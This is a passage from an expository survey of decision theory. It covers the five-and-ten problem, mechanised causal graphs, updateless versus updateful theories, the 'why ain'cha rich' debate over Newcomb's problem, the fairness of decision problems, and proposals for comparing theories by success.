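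The search also gives the wrong answer for some agents. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low give outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and A is a program that always returns Low. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Since A provably never returns Med, one can prove that if A returns Med, the outcome is 3. One can also prove that if A returns Med, the outcome is 2, but the search looks for the best outcome first. If it checks Med before High, it reports that Med is the best policy.

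### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can make the same kind of error about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Consider this statement, called S:

If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose the agent's program first checks whether S is provable. If it is, the agent takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This seems safe, because S looks obviously false. But the following argument is valid:

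1. Suppose S is provable. The agent then takes the $5.
2. It therefore gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S has a false condition and is also true.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove the statement in step 4. The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever a system like Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. So S is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

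The agent has not derived a contradiction from its axioms. S is true as a material conditional because the agent never takes the $10. But the agent needed to know what it would have received if it had taken the $10, and S is false as a claim about that.

The search that goes from best to worst avoids this trap when it evaluates itself. It looks first for a way to get $10, and it can easily prove that taking the $10 yields $10. It could choose the $5 if it first found a proof that it would not take the $5, since that would also prove "if I take the $5, I get $10". But taking the $5 would make the first proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists if the axioms prove only true statements. Soares and Fallenstein report that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the algorithm, when it evaluates itself, selects the best policy for which any outcome is provable.

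This repair doesn't help with the program that always returns Low, because that program does not act on what the search finds. It is not even clear what the right answer would mean for such a program. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and if not, how complex a program must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose High.

Using probabilities instead of proofs brings back the problem of conditioning on an action that has probability zero. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action avoids this problem, but the agent can still choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that expects to take $10 instead of $5 only if cosmic rays have disrupted its hardware. If the repair would cost $8, taking the $10 is evidence of a net gain of only $2, so the agent takes the $5.

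Researchers have since developed algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. An agent can use these algorithms to estimate a computation's result before it finishes, but they don't by themselves give it a way to work out what would follow from a statement it already knows to be false.

### Nodes for how a variable is determined

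MacDermott and colleagues instead use a mechanised causal graph, which gives each ordinary variable an extra parent called its mechanism. The mechanism determines how the variable responds to its other direct causes. For the umbrella vendor's sidewalk, the mechanism sets the probability that it is wet at 0.9 on rainy mornings and 0.1 on dry ones. Hosing the sidewalk intervenes on the variable, while building a roof over it intervenes on the mechanism.

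The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor adjusts its forecasts to the rule the agent follows. This arrow replaces the disposition node in explaining why the choice and the prediction are correlated. The theories then differ in how they calculate expected utility:

- EDT: E(U | choice = a, observations)
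- CDT: E(U | do(choice = a), observations)
- FDT: E(U | do(rule = r))

Unlike CDT, FDT is updateless, meaning that it sets the rule without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and its arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two features to get six theories. In the table, "updateful" means that the theory conditions on observations.

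| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, full | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem using only physical causes, because the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. So neither version gives a reason to add logical arrows.

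In the twin case, both players run the same source code, compiled separately for each. Intervening on the agent's rule could mean changing only the agent's own compiled program (the physical reading), or it could mean changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which also changes the twin's program (the logical reading). Updateless CDT uses the physical reading and defects, while FDT uses the logical reading and cooperates.

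In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the twin's, but the twin would draw the arrow in the opposite direction. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because each graph represents one agent's point of view. Yudkowsky's graph has a common parent above both players, so it is the same whichever player draws it.

TDT and CDT+E don't fit exactly into the table. TDT one-boxes when it sees a full box, as the updateless theories do, but it conditions on the coin's outcome in counterfactual mugging. CDT+E can cooperate with the twin using a purely physical graph, because it matches the two players' programs and then sets both players' decisions.

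Mechanism nodes also help in placing arrows from an agent to its predictor. Suppose the predictor fills a transparent box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing, and the agent follows the rule "one-box only if the box is empty". Any forecast will then be wrong. An arrow from the choice to the prediction also creates a loop in the graph, as with Poellinger's contours. MacDermott and colleagues recommend making predictions depend on the decision rule instead. The predictor can then forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which every rule determines, and the loop disappears.

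MacDermott and colleagues do not offer a way to discover the logical arrows, and they call this FDT's epistemic problem. EDT's probabilities can come from watching similar agents, and CDT's can come from an experiment that assigns actions at random. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could assign decision rules at random. They know of no experiment, even in principle, that would show what happens under a logical intervention.

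They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It conditions on the decision rule, so it can learn what it needs from observation, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined. This is attractive for a researcher who studies agents from outside and doesn't know which rules they follow. But an agent that already knows its own rule assigns probability zero to every other rule, so the difficulty with conditioning returns.

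### Recent work on the missing input

Work from 2025 and 2026 states the assumptions behind these graphs more explicitly but does not provide a general way to derive logical counterfactuals. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes decision theorists for often using causal diagrams as informal aids. He replaces the diagrams with structural equations, the kind of lists of assignments with independent error terms that Yudkowsky's argument also starts from. He adds one variable for the agent's own model of the world and another for the decision theory it follows, which separates what the agent believes from what is true. When two error terms are correlated, Sjölander adds their common cause as a new variable. A physical common cause would not be enough to explain the correlation between Yudkowsky's two calculators.

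*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents that are part of the world they predict. Game theory usually assumes that when one player considers a different action, the other players' policies stay the same. The paper drops this assumption and has the modeller specify how the policies may be related. When an agent considers an action it would never take under its current policy, it infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one and evaluates the action there, so even an action with probability zero has a defined value. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium, meaning that each player's policy is a best response. The answer still depends on the relations the modeller specifies, just as TDT's answer depends on its graph.

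Philosophers of logic approach the problem through counterpossibles, which are statements about what would be true if something impossible were true. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) draws on this literature, including the work of Lewis, Stalnaker and Timothy Williamson. On Lewis's account, every counterpossible is true. Both "if Andy's computation returned 'two-box', the box would be empty" and "if it returned 'two-box', the box would be full" are then true, so an agent can't use them to choose.

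A logic that makes some counterpossibles false would remove this obstacle, but the agent would still need to know which ones are false. In Drescher's example, supposing a different decision forces the agent to give up its belief about either the digit of pi or the contents of the box, and consistency alone does not determine which.

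## How to judge which theory does better

If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers receive $11,000. The case for TDT and CDT+E relies heavily on this difference. Philosophers know the argument by the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Yudkowsky writes that the goal in Newcomb's problem is to leave with as much money as possible, not to be reasonable.

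The question "Why aren't you rich?" doesn't favour TDT over EDT. An evidential agent also one-boxes and earns the same $990,000, without logical nodes or a proof that two programs match. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this success doesn't vindicate EDT because it doesn't generalize. When both boxes are transparent, evidential and causal agents both tend to end up poor, and a follower of some third theory could ask them the same question.

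Yudkowsky also doubts that people who one-box are following EDT. He asked four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's problem what they would do if the predictor were 90% accurate, and then gave them the soda problem, where EDT recommends chocolate ice cream. Three took one box, and all four chose vanilla, although one first said chocolate. The sample is too small to show how common these answers are, but neither CDT nor EDT recommends both taking one box and choosing vanilla, as three of the friends did.

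Earnings alone can't show which theory is better. In the chewing-gum case, people who abstain live longer on average, but almost nobody except defenders of EDT takes this as a reason to abstain. Anyone who argues that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is rational because one-boxers end up richer has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't support abstaining from gum.

### The causalist reply

Gibbard and Harper replied to the argument from riches in 1978 by saying that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis discussed the same challenge in his 1981 article "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Greene thinks they meant that the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational. Readers sometimes take them to mean that it rewards people for being irrational, which Greene points out would be false, because the predictor responds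 only to whether the agent will one-box. The claim Greene attributes to them is coherent, but it assumes that two-boxing is rational, so it can defend CDT against the argument from riches but can't independently support it.

James Joyce developed the reply further in 1999. In his version of the problem, a psychologist stops you on the way to the bank on Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he had deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer. Rachel, a causal theorist, accepts, and Irene refuses. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel says the million was never in her account, so $1,000 was the most she could have received.

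| | Accept the $1,000 | Refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel's options | $1,000 | $0 |
| Irene's options | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each woman would have had $1,000 more by accepting than by refusing. Rachel admits she wishes she were the type who refuses, but says she is wishing for Irene's options and not endorsing Irene's choice.

Yudkowsky objects that Rachel's wish is oddly specific. She wants to be someone who refuses the money, but she doesn't want Irene's genes or upbringing, and she would have been rich no matter what led her to refuse. A gum chewer who envies people without the gene really is in a different position, because changing how she decides would not change her genes. But Rachel can still say that by Monday she can no more change the type she was on Friday than she can change a gene.

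Gibbard and Harper also tried to show that the argument from riches leads to absurdity, using a version of the problem in which subjects can see what is in both boxes. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find a million dollars in the first box, and only 100 of these also take the $1,000 in the second. The other 9,900 explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who took it. Gibbard and Harper consider it absurd to leave the $1,000 when the million is already in view, and conclude that something must be wrong with any argument that recommends doing so.

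Yudkowsky replies that a choice can seem absurd merely because we judge it by our current way of deciding. He imagines Abby, whose brain has a fault that makes her pick the alphabetically first option whenever there are exactly four. She is offered a 50% chance of $1,000, a 90% chance of $10,000 or an 8% chance of $100. If someone adds a 10% chance of $10, she switches from the 90% gamble to the 8% one, because "eight" comes first alphabetically. The switch lowers her expected winnings by almost $9,000, yet any other choice feels absurd to her. She can still discover the fault by comparing what different ways of choosing would earn. The example shows that a feeling of absurdity is weak evidence, but a causal theorist can agree and still deny that comparing the earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers reveals a fault in CDT.

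### Which problems are fair

Some problems reward bad reasoning, so Yudkowsky can't count every loss against a theory. In his Alphabetical Box problem, a superintelligence that can read your thoughts threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. Taking the correct box in order to save her is not enough, because you would be choosing it for its consequences. Anyone who could rewrite their own mind to alphabetize on this occasion should do so, but that doesn't make alphabetizing a good way to choose.

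Yudkowsky therefore considers a problem fair only if it is "decision-determined". The rules that set the payoff may refer to what the agent decides or would decide, but not to how it reaches the decision or to its genes, name or age. Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor treats all one-boxers alike. Nozick's original version doesn't, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses by flipping a coin.

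A record of past results isn't enough to show that a problem is fair. Suppose vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for a day. If only people with the first genotype have ever tried B, the outcome will seem from the record to depend only on the choice. But under the rules of the problem it also depends on genotype, so people who know they have the second genotype would be foolish to choose A.

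CDT does as well as possible on a narrower class of problems that Yudkowsky calls action-determined, where the rules refer only to actions the agent has already taken. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff that goes with each decision and makes the decision with the best payoff. By construction, no other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems. Yudkowsky designed TDT to make the same choices as Gloria when it fully understands such a problem.

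Each theory is thus unbeatable on its own class, so the disagreement is about which class matters. Yudkowsky says that people constantly guess what others will do and treat them accordingly. His example is the psychologist Paul Ekman, who spent decades learning to read small movements of the face. Even a weak correlation between choice and prediction makes CDT's calculation inaccurate. If choosing one box raises the probability of a full box by 0.0001, CDT leaves out an expected gain of $100. This is less than the $1,000 in the other box, so taking both is still the best choice. But a small error could change a decision about how much to spend or where to set a cutoff.

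However, Yudkowsky uses the term "decision-determined problem" more broadly than its definition allows. Under the definition, the rules can refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never reaches the cash machine, and so never decides whether to pay. The hitchhiker problem therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if the driver's forecast depends only on that decision. Counterfactual mugging also falls outside it, because the predictor doesn't ask for money when the coin lands heads.

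### Choosing a decision procedure in advance

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own program, and it learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow with a predictor that has not yet examined it. Rewriting itself to take one box would cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing, so by CDT's own calculation the change raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. The agent would pay up to $979,000 to make the change. Yudkowsky calls a theory reflectively inconsistent if an agent that follows it would prefer to follow a different one.

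If the predictor has already examined the agent, the same rewrite has no effect on the opaque box and makes the agent $1,000 poorer. A CDT agent would then refuse the rewrite even if making it were free. The agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 at both times, but it treats the two situations differently because only an early commitment causes the predictor to fill the box.

Yudkowsky argues that the time of the decision shouldn't matter. An accurate predictor foresees a choice made on the spot just as well as one the agent committed to earlier, and people who take one box get the same amount either way. A causal theorist will reply that only people who commit early cause the good result.

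To cover problems that come without warning, Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a causal agent who resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in every decision-determined problem she meets. He concludes that Reena turns herself into Gloria. That conclusion is too strong, because CDT gives Reena no reason to include predictions made before her resolution. By CDT's calculation, she would do better to take one box if the predictor examined her after she made the resolution and both boxes if it examined her before.

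For example, suppose an agent rewrites itself in this way at noon. One predictor makes an exact copy of it that morning, and another makes one that afternoon. Each runs its copy through everything that follows and then offers the agent a separate Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts. The morning copy also rewrites itself at noon and then takes both boxes, so the agent gets $1,000 from the first predictor and $1,000,000 from the second. A TDT agent gets $1,000,000 from each. A CDT agent that can modify itself would therefore imitate TDT for future predictions but not for past ones, which are the cases that most clearly distinguish TDT from a CDT agent that plans ahead.

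EDT agents have a similar reason to bind themselves. In the soda problem, an EDT agent chooses chocolate ice cream after drinking the soda. Before the drink, a commitment to either flavour gives it no evidence about which soda it will receive. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000, while staying free to choose chocolate is worth $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to prevent its later choice. TDT chooses vanilla without a commitment because no arrow runs from its logical node to the soda.

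An agent that values its way of reasoning for its own sake might refuse all such changes. Yudkowsky recalls Isaac Asimov saying he would take only the box with $1,000, and imagines an agent too proud to accept the predictor's bribe. Such an agent avoids reflective inconsistency only because it cares more about how it reasons than about anything its reasoning achieves.

### A predictor that simulates somebody else

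A 2012 LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, tests whether a fair problem can make TDT lose to CDT. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't try to predict your choice. It tells you that before you entered the room, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if the agent took both. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual.

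A TDT player sees that its decision and the simulated agent's decision come from the same computation. It values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it takes one box. A CDT player works out that the simulated agent must have taken one box and that the opaque box is therefore full, so it takes both boxes.

| Player | Choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | One-box | $1,000,000 |
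| CDT | Two-box | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | Two-box | $1,001,000 |
| CDT+E, if it finds no match with the simulated program | Two-box | $1,001,000 |

The advantage can be much larger than $1,000. If the transparent box held $999,000, a TDT player would still take only the opaque box, and a CDT player would leave with $1,999,000.

The story needs a small repair. If the simulated agent hears the same announcement as the real player, it is told that a simulation has already happened, which is false unless there was an earlier simulation. The predictor can avoid this by telling each listener that they are either a player in the room or the simulated TDT agent. A CDT player knows that it isn't the simulated agent, so its calculation doesn't change.

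The post's author considers the problem at least as fair as Newcomb's. Its rules mention TDT, but they don't depend on which theory the player follows. The opaque box is full for everyone, so any player gets $1,000,000 for taking only that box and $1,001,000 for taking both. The problem seems to meet Yudkowsky's condition.

The problem can fail the fairness condition only when we consider what a TDT player would have received by taking both boxes. According to TDT, the simulated agent would then have taken both too, and the player would have received $1,000. According to CDT, the $1,000,000 would still have been there, and the player would have received $1,001,000. Whether all two-boxers would receive the same payoff therefore depends on which theory we use, so fairness can't serve as a neutral test between them.

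A defender of TDT can say that no TDT player could have won $1,001,000, because any reasoning that led it to take both boxes would also have led the predictor to leave one of them empty. Rachel gave Irene the same kind of answer when she said that the larger prize was never available to someone like her. The defender's answer relies on a link between matching computations, while Rachel's relies on the past being fixed. Anyone who accepts only one of these answers needs a reason to prefer its account of what was available.

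Another reply is that the predictor singles out TDT unfairly, as a demon might single out people who believe the sky is blue. A participant in an online discussion of the problem removed this asymmetry by having the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so the opaque box is full only if the coin selects TDT. A TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000, while a CDT player takes both and averages $501,000. CDT still does better, even though the predictor now treats the two theories alike. CDT players benefit when the simulated TDT agent takes one box, and TDT players lose out when the simulated CDT agent takes both.

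In the original post's second problem, the player may take one of ten closed boxes. The predictor simulates a TDT agent many times and puts $1,000,000 in the box the agent is least likely to take. If there is a tie, it uses the box with the lowest number. A TDT agent does best by choosing each box with equal probability. This produces a tie, so the money goes in box 1, and the TDT player has a 10% chance of finding it, or 0.1% with 1,000 boxes. A CDT player can work this out and take box 1 every time.

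One could set the same trap for other theories by simulating their followers instead, so the trap is a poor reason to reject TDT in particular. But it does give reason to doubt that any theory will do best in every problem where nothing examines the player's reasoning. One could avoid the trap by excluding every problem whose rules refer to a particular program, but that would also exclude ordinary games against an opponent whose program the player knows.

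### Varying the act or varying the theory

Greene treats the argument about riches as a disagreement over how to design an experiment. A pharmacist who wants to know whether a drug works changes the treatment, keeps other influences the same, and observes the result. Greene proposes to test decision theories the same way, using thought experiments, and to accept whichever theory produces the best average results. He borrows the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without communicating, with a prize for a match. A player who picks at random matches half the time, but most people say heads and do better. Schelling concluded that a rule that succeeds is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

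In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the experimenter changes. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the box's contents fixed, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter gives agents different decision theories before the prediction, the predictor responds to the difference, and agents who follow one-boxing theories earn far more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene thinks a supporter of one-boxing can accept the general aims of CDT and disagree only about whether to test acts or theories.

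An evidential theorist would use a third design and observe the average earnings of people who choose each act, without holding the prediction fixed. The designs give the following recommendations.

| What the experiment compares | Newcomb's problem | Full transparent box | Chewing gum | Simulated TDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, with everything they don't cause held fixed | One box loses $1,000 | One box loses $1,000 | Chew | Two-box |
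| Average results of people who choose each act | One-box | Two-box | Abstain | Two-box |
| Theories that agents adopt before any prediction | One-box | One-box | Chew | Two-box |

In the gum problem, the second row uses averages for everyone, without separating people who feel an urge to chew from those who don't. The last column assumes that changing the player's theory does not change the simulated program.

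Greene prefers to vary theories because it seems odd that being rational should make someone worse off. He considers the test meaningful only if the agents have accurate beliefs, face no limits on their thinking, and receive payoffs that don't essentially refer to the theory they use. The last condition excludes the case of a demon that kills causal theorists. It doesn't clearly exclude the case of the simulated TDT agent, since the predictor refers to TDT whether or not the player uses it.

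Greene's approach also gives less support to TDT than the table suggests. In his approach, an experiment on decision theories starts when the agent can first adopt one. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, changing the agent's theory cannot change the forecast. Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. TDT one-boxes even in such cases if the forecast came from the same computation as the agent's choice.

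Philosophers had already proposed several theories that aim at success in this sense, and Greene finds gaps in each. David Gauthier recommended acting on plans that were best at an earlier time, but didn't specify which time. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans it has actually made, so it two-boxes if it first hears of the problem after the prediction. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy it would have chosen with the beliefs it held before it had any evidence. If it evaluates strategies causally, it needs to know how likely it was to find itself before the prediction rather than after. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual prizes, it two-boxes when that probability is below about 0.001, and it is hard to see how an agent without evidence could assign the probability. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid this problem because it doesn't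 depend on the order of events.

### Imposing a theory on a whole population

Sjölander compares decision theories by asking which one a policymaker should promote, perhaps through education, to make people as well off as possible on average. He writes D for the theory a person follows and U(d) for the utility that person would have if someone set D to d. By this measure, the best theory is the one with the highest E(U(d)), the average of U(d) over the whole population.

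In his equations for Newcomb's problem, the predictor can use background facts such as age and education, and it may also pick up effects of D, for example in a person's eye movements. With x for the small prize and z for the large one, the measure becomes:

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × P(full box under d)

CDT agents always take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much imposing CDT instead of EDT on a population raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT does better on average if Δ < x / z, where x / z is 0.001 with the usual prizes.

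| Chance of a full box if everyone follows EDT | Chance if everyone follows CDT | Δ | EDT average | CDT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50% | 49.9% | 0.001 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first row can hold even if the predictor is very accurate in the current population. For example, the predictor might go only by education, much as MacAskill's predictor went by nationality. Teaching everyone CDT would then change their choices but not the forecasts, so the argument from riches needs evidence that the forecasts would also change if people changed how they decide.

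Sjölander compares EDT and CDT by name, but the result covers any theory under which everyone makes the same choice, as long as the predictor responds the same way to theories that lead to the same choice. Followers of TDT therefore earn the same as followers of EDT when both take one box. Someone who chooses at random might earn more than either. For example, if the predictor leaves the box empty only when it thinks two-boxing is more likely than not, someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time will average $1,000,490.

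He introduces a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT), in which each person should maximize their own utility under an intervention on the act. His version of CDT uses the average effect in the population instead. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, with a good result worth 1 and a bad one 0. If everyone follows his version of CDT, they all smoke and their average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT and knows which group they are in, each does what suits them and the average is 1.

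Sjölander proves that no theory beats PDT if people's relevant beliefs are correct and their theory affects their utility only through what they do. Much of PDT's advantage over CDT comes from how he defines CDT. Causal theorists usually let agents use what they know about themselves, and Sjölander suspects that some of them already had something like PDT in mind. The proof doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem when the predictor detects the person's theory, because the theory then also affects whether the opaque box is full. People who follow PDT take both boxes and earn the same as those who follow CDT.

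The measure also depends on whose theory the policymaker can change. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have them. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent in this position has a much worse life than a CDT agent.

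That is correct if only the son's theory changes, since a son who follows CDT still has his FDT father and can stay childless. But if the father had followed CDT too, he would have avoided having children and the son would probably not exist. Sjölander's equations treat people as acting independently, so his measure could not rank the theories in a case like this without further links between agents.
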